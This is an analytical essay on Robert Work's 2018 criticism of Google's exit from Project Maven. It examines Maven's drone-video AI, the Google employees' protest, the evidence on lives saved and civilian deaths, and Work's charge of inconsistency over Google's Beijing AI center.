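# Robert Work's criticism of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

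## Project Maven, Google's contract and the employees' protest

On 26 June 2018 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, criticized Google for deciding to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program he had founded fourteen months earlier. Maven used artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video. Google had worked on it since late 2017, and thousands of the company's employees had signed a letter asking it to stop. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. At a technology conference in Washington, Work argued that this decision could lead to deaths. He also thought the employees were inconsistent, because he had heard no complaint from them about the AI research center Google was setting up in Beijing. The dispute raised the question of what a technology company owes to national defense, which the Pentagon and the AI companies were still fighting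 over in late 2026.

### Work and the memo of April 2017

Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, where he commanded artillery units, and retired as a colonel in 2001. He later served as under secretary of the Navy and ran a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. In May 2014 he became deputy secretary of defense, the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon, and held the post under Presidents Obama and Trump until July 2017.

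In that office, he worried most that Russia and China were wearing away America's lead in military technology. He responded with the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to win the lead back. In April 2017, Breaking Defense, a trade news site, described AI as the strategy's centerpiece. Work wanted machines that would quickly sort large amounts of data and show the patterns to a human decision-maker, not robot soldiers.

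The idea for Maven came from a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor. Work liked it and asked for a demonstration. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the program, reports that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

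On 26 April 2017 Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had to make better use of AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", which he did not name. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. The military uses that phrase for going through footage, working out what it shows and passing the result on.

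Work also set out the steps. The team would organize people to label data, and would write, buy or adapt algorithms that could learn from the labels. After finding the computing power to run them, it would build the results into existing military programs in 90-day "sprints", though the department often takes years to field new technology. If the first sprints succeeded, the team would carry similar technology into other areas of defense intelligence. Work wanted monthly reports, the first within five days.

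He did not mention targeting, weapons or strikes in the memo. He wrote of "actionable intelligence" and better "military decision-making", which could include a decision to attack. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers wanted AI for targeting from the outset, and Maven grew into a targeting system.

Work had commercial ties to the field when he criticized Google, though these don't settle whether his arguments were right. Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) noted that he had recently joined the board of advisors of Govini, a data company that sells to the government. He had also joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon after leaving office. According to The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* (2018), he was a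 principal at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that helps technology firms sell to the Pentagon. WestExec's business depended on technology firms wanting military work, so Google's withdrawal was unwelcome there too.

### What the software did with a frame of video

Before Maven, analysts counted cars and people in drone video by eye and typed the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. Allen (2017) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the Pentagon wanted to automate this. A single drone could record many terabytes of data a day. After a roadside bombing, analysts could rewind the video, see who had planted the bomb and follow that person back to where they came from. But counting took up analysts' time, and nobody looked at most of the footage.

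A computer stores a frame of video as a grid of numbers that give the color of each point. Maven's software passed these numbers through a neural network, a program that learns what a truck looks like from examples rather than hand-written rules. For each object it finds, a detector of this kind typically returns an estimated location in the frame, a class, and a confidence score. The software can then mark the object on the screen or raise an alert for an analyst to review.

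By December 2017, Allen wrote, workers had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because a truck looks very different from directly above at high altitude than it does at an angle from lower down. The first goal was to recognize 38 classes of object, Cukor said in July 2017 in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". People familiar with the program later told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that the algorithms tagged types of object and helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but did not choose targets or order strikes.

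Work explained the need for the project by saying that three teams of seven people, working constantly, could look through about 15 percent of the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* presents this as a share of all the footage the military captures. That cannot be right, because thousands of people were analyzing drone video at the time. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* gives a more believable version, in which the 21 analysts were watching the output of one sensor system, Gorgon Stare, whose cluster of cameras films a very wide area at once.

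If 21 people cover 15 percent, full coverage at the same rate would take 140 people (21 ÷ 0.15) for that one system. Cukor hoped that software would let each analyst do two or three times as much. On Work's figures, that would raise coverage to between 30 and 45 percent, or cut the staff needed for full coverage to between 47 and 70. Even if Maven had met that goal, analysts would have left more than half of this video unwatched, unless the Pentagon also hired more of them or trusted the software to decide which parts nobody needed to see.

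The early software fell short of that goal. The team put its first algorithms into use in December 2017, and that month Allen called the project's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from users. But according to Kraus's summary of Manson's later interviews, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It was occasionally useful later, and once detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson's account deserves more weight because she spoke to people who had used the system for longer than a few weeks.

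### Google's part and what it was worth

Google had quietly signed up by September 2017. Its contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed, according to company emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The best figure comes from a September email by Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, who put the whole deal at between $25 million and $30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months.

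Black also wrote that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept read this as the revenue Google expected, but her words fit the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven at least as well. The Pentagon later requested exactly $250 million for the program for fiscal 2021. The sales team was also interested in business beyond Maven. Black tied the project to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services, apparently a reference to a contract worth $10 billion over ten years that Google hoped to win. She called the Pentagon's help in speeding up Google's security certification "priceless".

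Google described its role modestly in public. In March 2018, Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* cited a Google spokeswoman, who said the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building machine-learning programs, to help identify objects in unclassified data. She said the technology flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

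An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained shows that Google did more than supply a free toolkit. In October 2017 a Google team went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product. About 50 people at Google were working on the project, and engineers kept adjusting the product with the military, including its user interface.

It is less clear how much of Google's work had reached the field when the protest began, but troops had probably not yet used its software. *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018) cites two people familiar with Maven who said in late May 2018 that another company had built the systems then in use on drone missions overseas. Google's timeline set the first user tests for June 2018. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms later supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

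### The letter and the resignations

Most of Google's staff knew nothing about the contract until late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. The press reported it within days. Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons".

Google employees responded with a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, which became public on 4 April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted it in full. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Google to cancel its part in Maven at once and to adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

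The employees thought Greene's assurance ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications". They argued that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to help fly drones or launch weapons once Google delivered it. They called Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine" and said it was unacceptable to help the government with surveillance and with "potentially lethal outcomes". They also said Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for what it made to others.

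Much of the letter concerns Google's position. The employees predicted that Maven would do lasting damage to the company's brand and its ability to hire, when the public already distrusted AI. They acknowledged that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part in Maven, but argued that Google was different because of its motto, "don't be evil", and its reach into the lives of billions of users.

Reports of the number of signers range from 3,100 to more than 4,600, mainly because people kept signing. The letter had more than 3,100 names on 4 April, according to The Washington Times (2018). *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) put the number at about 4,000 in mid-May. News reports on 26 June, the day of Work's speech, put it above 4,600, though some outlets were still printing the April number. Google had about 70,000 employees, so between 4 and 7 percent of them signed.

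About a dozen employees resigned; later reports say 13. Several explained their reasons to Gizmodo (2018) in May. Some believed that people, not algorithms, should do work that might end in someone's death, or that Google should do no military work. Others were angrier at management, which they found less open and less willing to listen than it used to be. One could no longer honestly advise anyone to take a job at Google, and so saw no reason to stay. In April, a Google spokesperson had defended the technology as "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious tasks, an argument Work would later use against the company.

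### The withdrawal and the AI Principles

On Friday 1 June 2018 Greene told employees at a weekly staff meeting that there would be no follow-up contract. Three people described the meeting to the press, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) carries part of their account. They said Greene explained that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", and that it had taken on the work when it was seeking military business more aggressively. On their account, she gave a business reason and did not concede that the employees were right about the ethics. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, likewise reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion.

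Google kept working on the contract until its 18 months ran out in March 2019, rather than cancelling it immediately as the employees had asked. The Intercept (2019) reported that a Google executive had told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Maven also kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by a different firm, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

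Google partly met the second demand, for a policy, on 7 June 2018, when it published its AI Principles. Alongside seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, the company listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google dropped the exclusion of weapons in February 2025.

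Google's principles were much narrower than the ban on all "warfare technology" that the employees had wanted, and they might not have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that flags a truck for an analyst is arguably to save the analyst's time, and Google did not specify which surveillance norms it meant. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles would keep the company out of similar programs.

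In the same document, Google promised to continue working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and to look actively for more such work. In May, before Google published the principles and while employees were still signing the petition, its salespeople were handing out pitch sheets at a special-operations conference in Tampa, Florida.

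## Work's argument that leaving Maven could cost lives

Work made his criticism on 26 June 2018 at the Defense One Tech Summit, a military technology conference in Washington. He shared the stage with the chief executive of Govini, a data company he advised. He said that Google's decision to leave Maven could cost lives, that its employees had not objected to the company's AI center in China, and that nobody at Google had consulted the Pentagon first.

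At least five trade publications covered the speech, but they quoted its central line differently. Breaking Defense, MeriTalk and C4ISRNET all quote Work as saying that Maven "might save 500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians" from attack. Defense One's version includes Americans and allies but not civilians, and Air & Space Forces Magazine ended the quotation at "500". The three matching versions are probably closest to what he said. The mention of civilians matters because it extends his argument beyond saving lives on his own side. Breaking Defense and MeriTalk also both quote a concession he made to the employees: "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot."

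### What Work meant by "moral hazard"

Work said the employees had "created an enormous moral hazard for themselves". (Breaking Defense has "to themselves".) In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full theft insurance, for example, has less reason to lock the car because the insurer pays if it is stolen. It is therefore odd to speak of creating a moral hazard for yourself.

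None of the five reporters recorded an explanation, so this is interpretation. Work may have meant something close to the economists' idea, with Google's engineers keeping a clear conscience while soldiers and civilians bore the risk. Defense One's paraphrase suggests this reading, since it has Work wanting employees who worried about killing to consider that they would increase the risks for someone else. An economist would more likely call that an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on outsiders.

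He more likely meant a moral danger, that by refusing to help, the employees had exposed themselves to blame for deaths they could have prevented. This reading makes better sense of "for themselves" and fits MeriTalk's version, in which Work says that Maven could easily save lives and then that "that's why" the employees had created the hazard. If so, the phrase is a label for his conclusion and adds no further argument.

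### Lives saved and lives taken

The employees feared that their software would one day help to kill someone. Work agreed that it might, but argued that it might also save people. According to Breaking Defense, he thought it could help the military stop a terrorist attack or avoid hitting the wrong people. His argument implies that anyone who counts the deaths Maven might cause should also count the deaths that might follow from refusing to build it.

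That much is hard to deny, but it shows only that refusing may do harm. Work gave a number for the lives saved but not for the lives taken, so his audience could not compare them. The employees could also have accepted that harm and still refused, if they thought helping to kill a person was worse than failing to save one. Their letter suggested this view when it said that Google could not hand its moral responsibility to others. To persuade people who hold it, Work needed a reason to treat the two kinds of death alike, and the reports of his speech don't include one.

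Speakers on a later panel that day doubted that anyone should count lives saved. Heather Roff, an associate fellow at Cambridge University, said the measure starts to hide the "second, third, and fourth-order effects" of a technology. She pointed out that Google is a multinational and that by helping the US defense industry it might also help other countries. Christina Monaco asked, "how many lives do you save if you avoid an action?" She was chief ventures officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the government and later took over much of Maven.

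Monaco's question is hard for both sides to answer, because there are no deaths to count when analysts prevent a bombing, or when a commander calls off a strike or never considers one. Roff's objection is a weaker answer to Work. Side effects are a reason to count more carefully, but she did not show that they would outweigh 500 lives, or any other number.

### The difference Google's absence made

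Work offered the figure of 500 lives as an illustration, not an estimate. Even a real estimate of the lives Maven saved would not show the effect of Google's withdrawal, because the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. The withdrawal led only to the loss of lives that Maven would have saved with Google but failed to save without it. An estimate of that loss would also have to subtract any deaths that Maven caused.

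The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that the replacement suppliers are somewhat slower and less capable than Google.

| | Google stays | Google leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that Maven prevents | 100 | 80 |
| Civilian deaths from extra strikes that Maven makes possible | 40 | 35 |
| Net lives saved | 60 | 45 |

In this case, Google's departure leads to 15 more deaths, not 100. If the extra strikes instead kill 130 civilians when Google stays and 100 when it leaves, Maven causes 30 more deaths than it prevents with Google and 20 more without it, so Google saves 10 people by leaving. Whether leaving saves or loses lives can therefore change even if the number of deaths prevented, the only number Work talked about, stays the same. The table also leaves out enemy fighters, whom some of the employees might have wanted to include.

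An estimate of Maven's effect on the number of deaths should include extra strikes, because a military that finds targets faster can attack more of them. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, later raised it to 5,000.

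Google's absence apparently did little at first to slow Maven's work on detection algorithms. The program kept using Google's until 2020, and Manson told The Wire China that Amazon and Microsoft supplied others. Work had worried that Google might be, in MeriTalk's version, "a canary in the coal mine that will start a stampede". No stampede followed, though Google's decision would have set Maven back far more if one had.

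The larger loss was the display that Colonel Cukor, Maven's chief, had wanted Google to build. Manson called it "a kind of Google Earth for war" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. When Google decided not to renew its contract, Cukor telephoned Palantir, a data-analysis company he had worked with in Afghanistan, and flew out to pitch the project. Palantir was reluctant because it wanted to analyze data rather than make what its people saw as a fancy interface. Over about six months, in competition with other firms, it developed a pilot that became the Maven Smart System. Cukor had never got the team he wanted at Google, so it is far from certain that Google would have built the display sooner or better.

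The most specific attempt to blame Google for deaths came from a member of the Maven team. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike in which Maven played no part killed ten Afghan civilians. According to Kraus, the team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the effort to use AI to analyze drone video. This is right only if the protest caused a delay that still mattered more than two years after Google's contract ended. The software would also have had to be good enough to show the crew their mistake, and correctly labeling a car does not reveal who is driving it. The claim might be true, but it is an assertion by someone with a stake in the program.

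### The "least objectionable" task

Work thought Maven was a strange project for the employees to protest. He told the summit that the Pentagon had chosen what it considered the "least objectionable thing", teaching AI to look for things on video. He also called Maven a "pathfinder" that would show military operators what AI could do.

These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A pathfinder project is meant to lead to others, so an engineer deciding whether to work on one has reason to ask what those will be. Manson found that Maven's founders wanted targeting from the outset, which answers much of that question. She told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not appear even in internal discussions. Targeting with AI was controversial and untested. It also belonged to military operations, whereas Maven had started as an intelligence project, and its backers did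 not want it to fail before it had properly begun.

Work told Manson that he had always seen AI as a stepping stone to autonomy. He used "autonomy at rest" for a digital system that finds targets and acts as mission control, and "autonomy on the move" for putting AI on drones, uncrewed fleets and weapons. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven Smart System is essentially Work's autonomy at rest, though people still take part at several stages.

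She also found that Google's own product was part of the plan. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes Cukor's idea for the display that Google was meant to make, in which an operator would click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. So the employees were right to suspect that the military wanted more than a faster way to sort video. Work partly acknowledged this when he conceded at the summit that Maven might lead to a strike, which was franker than Google's statement that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

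Analyzing video from combat drones was also probably not the least objectionable task available. In September 2022 Work told reporters that "everyone" in the military was now using AI to predict which machine parts were about to fail, according to the transcript in the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). Few who signed the letter would have feared that a warning about a worn-out part would kill someone, although a strict opponent of all military work would have refused that task too. The Pentagon had far more footage than analysts, which made drone video a sensible choice and the most useful task, but did not make it less objectionable.

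### Human review and the "bank shot"

Of the five publications, only C4ISRNET reported that Work called the employees' logic "a bank shot", a billiards shot that bounces off the cushion before it reaches its target. He meant that the software could contribute to a death only indirectly, because people would review its output before anyone used it in a strike.

That was a fair description of Maven in 2018, when analysts checked what the software flagged. How much protection this check gives depends on whether the reviewers have the time and information to disagree. There can be very few steps between a detection and an attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected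 a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

A person did make the decision at Barisha, as Work had promised. But nobody would have considered attacking the vehicle if the software hadn't found it. If Barakat's account is right, Maven helped cause the kind of errant strike that Work hoped it would prevent.

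People have played a smaller part since then. According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, the team behind the Maven Smart System counted six points in its decision process that involved a person, and computers were replacing people at three of them. A human still made the final decision to strike. One officer told her he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

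Work does not think a person has to approve every step. At the 2022 briefing he distinguished a human "in the loop", who must authorize each stage of an attack, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can stop it. He said the Defense Department did not require a human in the loop, and that requiring one would slow things down so much that autonomy would bring no advantage. This did not contradict what he had said in 2018, because he was talking about autonomous weapons, such as ships' defenses against incoming missiles, and not about Maven. He also said to "get rid of the human" if a reviewer merely does what the machine recommends.

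### How Maven has performed

At the same briefing, Work said the military would not use an autonomous system that caused worse collateral damage than people working without it. He was confident about computer vision because in 2015 machines started to beat people at picking out objects in images.

Maven's software did much worse than that in the field. The operators in Somalia who disconnected it had good reason to, because it judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked everything in sight. Manson told Hendrix that the team had chosen Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". A Maven specialist then worked among the analysts and persuaded them to try again. After that, the software detected the person in the bushes during a live raid. Missing someone like that could get soldiers killed, and this detection is the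 clearest documented example of the benefit Work had in mind.

The algorithms also failed when the scenery changed. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, they could not recognize objects in snow, or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, until the suppliers retrained them on new satellite images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

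Software that is less accurate than a person could still be useful because it can scan all the video. Work said analysts watched 15 percent of the video from the Gorgon Stare cameras. If they identified 84 percent of what they saw, they would catch about 13 percent of what was there (0.15 × 0.84). Software that scanned all the video and identified 60 percent of what was there would catch far more. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and systems, and people would have to weed out a great many of the software's mistakes.

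The only before-and-after figures on whether Maven saved civilians come from Somalia, and they are discouraging. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike.

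Maven probably doesn't explain most of that. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and lower-level commanders could now approve them. The operators also weren't using the software at first. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of other factors. The figures don't show that Maven killed civilians, but they don't support the claim that it protected them either.

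The war in Ukraine supports Work's argument better, at least for the lives of allies. After Russia's invasion in 2022, a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to find possible targets and pass them to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day. Ukraine could then strike them with American rockets. This probably saved Ukrainian lives, though nobody has published a count. But it did so by helping Ukraine attack Russian forces, which is the kind of targeting that Google's employees feared.

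The Pentagon used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. According to Airwars (2026), the strike killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children. Within two weeks, The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to the US military and that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

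Later reports disagree about how much AI was to blame. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder relates a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share data. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according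 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

These accounts could all be true. People may have left an outdated entry in a database, the software may have suggested it as a target, and a reviewer with a thousand other targets to check may have approved it. Work's defenders can say that the original mistake was human and that better software would have found the analyst's note. The employees can reply that human review was the safeguard Work had offered them, and that it failed. Neither side can blame the deaths on Google's decision, because Google had left Maven seven years earlier and Palantir had since built a very different system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, responded by tightening its targeting procedures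 and using more AI to check its intelligence.

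## Work's charge of inconsistency over China

Work also accused Google's employees of a double standard. He told the summit that Google had opened an AI center in China and that China had a concept called "military-civil fusion". According to MeriTalk, he said that "anything that's going on in the AI center in China" was going to the Chinese government and would "ultimately end up in the hands of the Chinese military". He added, "I didn't see any Google employees saying, 'Hmm, maybe we shouldn't do that.'"

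Brody and Nix (2018) recorded almost the same words in *Ex-Defense Official 'Alarmed' About Google Retreat From AI Plan*, and Google did not immediately reply to them. The version in Breaking Defense, that the center's work is "going to be used by the military", is stronger, because an army can have a research paper without using it.

Set out as an argument, the remark has three premises and a conclusion:

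1. The employees refuse to do work that may help a military harm people.
2. All the work of the Google AI China Center reaches the Chinese military.
3. The employees did not object to the center.
4. So their stance is inconsistent.

The conclusion follows only if work that "reaches" a military also helps it harm people, in the sense the employees cared about.

### Which principle the employees held

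Work summed up the Google employees' objection as a fear that the data could "down the line, at some point, cause harm to human life". A principle that broad would cover much of what Google does. The company publishes research on image recognition and gives away its TensorFlow toolkit, and any army can download both. An employee who refused all work that might someday contribute to a death could hardly have stayed at Google, even if the company had no center in Beijing.

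The employees asked only that Google keep out of "the business of war" and never "build warfare technology", a demand about what Google makes and for whom. Google's engineers knew the customer and the purpose of their work under the Maven contract. Researchers who publish a better way to train a neural network have no military customer and can't know who will use it. A person can refuse the contract and still do the research without contradiction, much as a chemist can refuse a job in an explosives factory and still publish papers on nitrogen compounds.

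Work's charge is stronger if it rests on the employees' point that Google could not hand its moral responsibility to others. That point suggests a duty to consider what recipients will probably do with Google's work. Anyone who accepts this duty should care whether Google's research reaches the Chinese army. They might even care more about that than about Maven, because Google can negotiate terms with the Pentagon or end a contract, but it has no say over what the Chinese army does with a leaked idea. The charge then depends on how much the Beijing center actually passed on to the Chinese army.

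### The center in Beijing

Google announced its AI China Center on 13 December 2017 at a developers' event in Shanghai. It was Google's first such center in Asia, after others in New York, Toronto, London and Zurich. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017) that it would do basic AI research and that she would lead it with Jia Li, the head of research and development at Google's cloud AI group. She wrote that the "science of AI has no borders" and that the researchers would publish their work, while the center would fund conferences and work closely with Chinese scientists.

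Breaking Defense reported that Google was setting up its AI center in Beijing with "several hundred China-based engineers", which makes it sound large. *Google to open AI center in Beijing* (Shi, 2017) described a small group of researchers supported by hundreds of engineers, and Li wrote that this support would come from Google China's engineering teams. So the center probably had few researchers, and many of the engineers probably already worked for Google in China.

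Google later added a note to Li's announcement saying that it had disbanded the "small AI Center" after two years and does not do AI research in China.

### How far military-civil fusion compels companies

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, talent and resources between civilian companies, universities and the armed forces. Earlier versions date to the 1980s, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy. Breaking Defense explained Work's remark by reporting that the Chinese army had relationships with every major company and university, and that people there had a patriotic duty to give it information.

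In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by CNAS, the think tank Work had once run, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai concluded that military-civil fusion was still mostly an aspiration. State-owned arms makers guarded their monopolies, and private firms that wanted to sell to the army struggled with red tape, as American firms do with the Pentagon. Only a small proportion of private companies had taken part in defense projects. One of the four myths Kania and Laskai listed about the policy was that research collaboration between Americans and Chinese is almost certain to end up supporting the Chinese military, which is very close to what Work had said.

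Another myth was that Chinese law requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion. In a shorter Defense One article, *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), the two wrote that Beijing was preparing legislation to promote the policy but making slow progress, and that it seemed to rely more on incentives than on coercion. But they also wrote that China's party-state needs no law to make a company hand over technology, and that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

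When Work spoke, Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) already required every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, warned that Chinese law puts such duties on foreign firms too. Chinese officials could therefore probably have demanded material from a Google laboratory in Beijing. But Article 7 concerns intelligence work, and a power to demand particular things does not mean that all of a laboratory's work goes to the army.

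Later evidence suggests that civilian suppliers have become important to the Chinese military, at least in AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Some research institutions with no well-documented defense ties also won contracts. However, 11 of the top 15 contract winners were established defense suppliers, and CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the change.

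These figures make Work's general worry more reasonable than it looked in 2021, but they don't justify the word "anything". The Chinese firms in CSET's data bid for military contracts because they wanted the business, so their bids are little evidence of whether a foreign company would lose control of its research.

### What a laboratory passes on besides papers

Much of what Work said was true but unremarkable, because Google had set up the center to publish. Both the Chinese military and the Pentagon could read its papers, and a laboratory's location hardly affects who can use published research. MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) argued five months before Work's speech that because AI researchers publish so openly, a breakthrough in Berkeley will almost certainly strengthen some surveillance technology in Beijing.

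Location matters more for what people learn on the job. A paper usually leaves out most of the approaches that failed and many of the small decisions that made the successful one work. Researchers who have solved a basic problem at Google can take the core of the solution to another employer and apply it to new data without copying any files. MacroPolo noted that the founders of four leading Chinese facial-recognition companies, including SenseTime and Yitu, all had research experience at top American laboratories, among which it counted Microsoft's research arm in Asia.

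Basic AI research is also almost inherently dual-use. A neural network that recognizes images better can sort holiday photos, pick out a face in a crowd, or find a truck in drone video. Google could refuse to sell products to the Chinese security services, and MacroPolo expected it to, but the company had no comparable way to control what its former staff did with their skills.

In IEEE Spectrum's 2019 article *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, Kania said there was "a real risk" of Google's work in China benefiting the Chinese military, including through technology transfer and the training of talent. Some of Google's current and potential partners, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, were committed to military-civil fusion. But she knew of no definitive evidence in open sources that Google had directly helped Chinese military technology, and she said the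 risks were "not unique to the case of Google". Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centers in China, so the same risk applied to Amazon and Microsoft, which were also working on Maven.

As with Maven, Google's work in China should be judged by the difference it made. China already had many AI researchers. Li noted in her announcement that Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015. MacroPolo thought that China's own experts had the tools to build a comprehensive surveillance state whatever Google did in Beijing. Google's small group there, which lasted two years, probably added little to China's capabilities. Some of its know-how may well have reached the Chinese military eventually. That is a much weaker claim than Work's, though it could still trouble an employee who thinks any contribution to killing is wrong.

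### What the employees had said about China

Work had not seen the employees object, and he inferred that they did not. He was probably right that there had been no public protest. The Maven letter did not mention the center, and no public campaign against it by Google's staff is known from the six months between its announcement and his speech. Shortly after the announcement, Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, asked how Google would make sure that none of its AI research was used by "China's security apparatus".

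Silence is weak evidence of approval, however. Work had left the government a year earlier and could not see Google's internal discussions. The center also looked like another research office, whereas Maven was a military contract that Google had kept quiet about. Consistency also has to be judged person by person, and Work could not know what each of the letter's thousands of signers thought about Beijing. Some may have disliked the center but cared more about Maven, and others may never have heard of the center.

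The employees did protest about China a few weeks later. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a prototype search engine that Google had designed to comply with Chinese censorship and that reportedly linked people's searches to their phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness and more say over the company's work. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned. In November hundreds of employees signed a public letter against the project, though a few others defended it because they thought Chinese users needed an alternative to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly.

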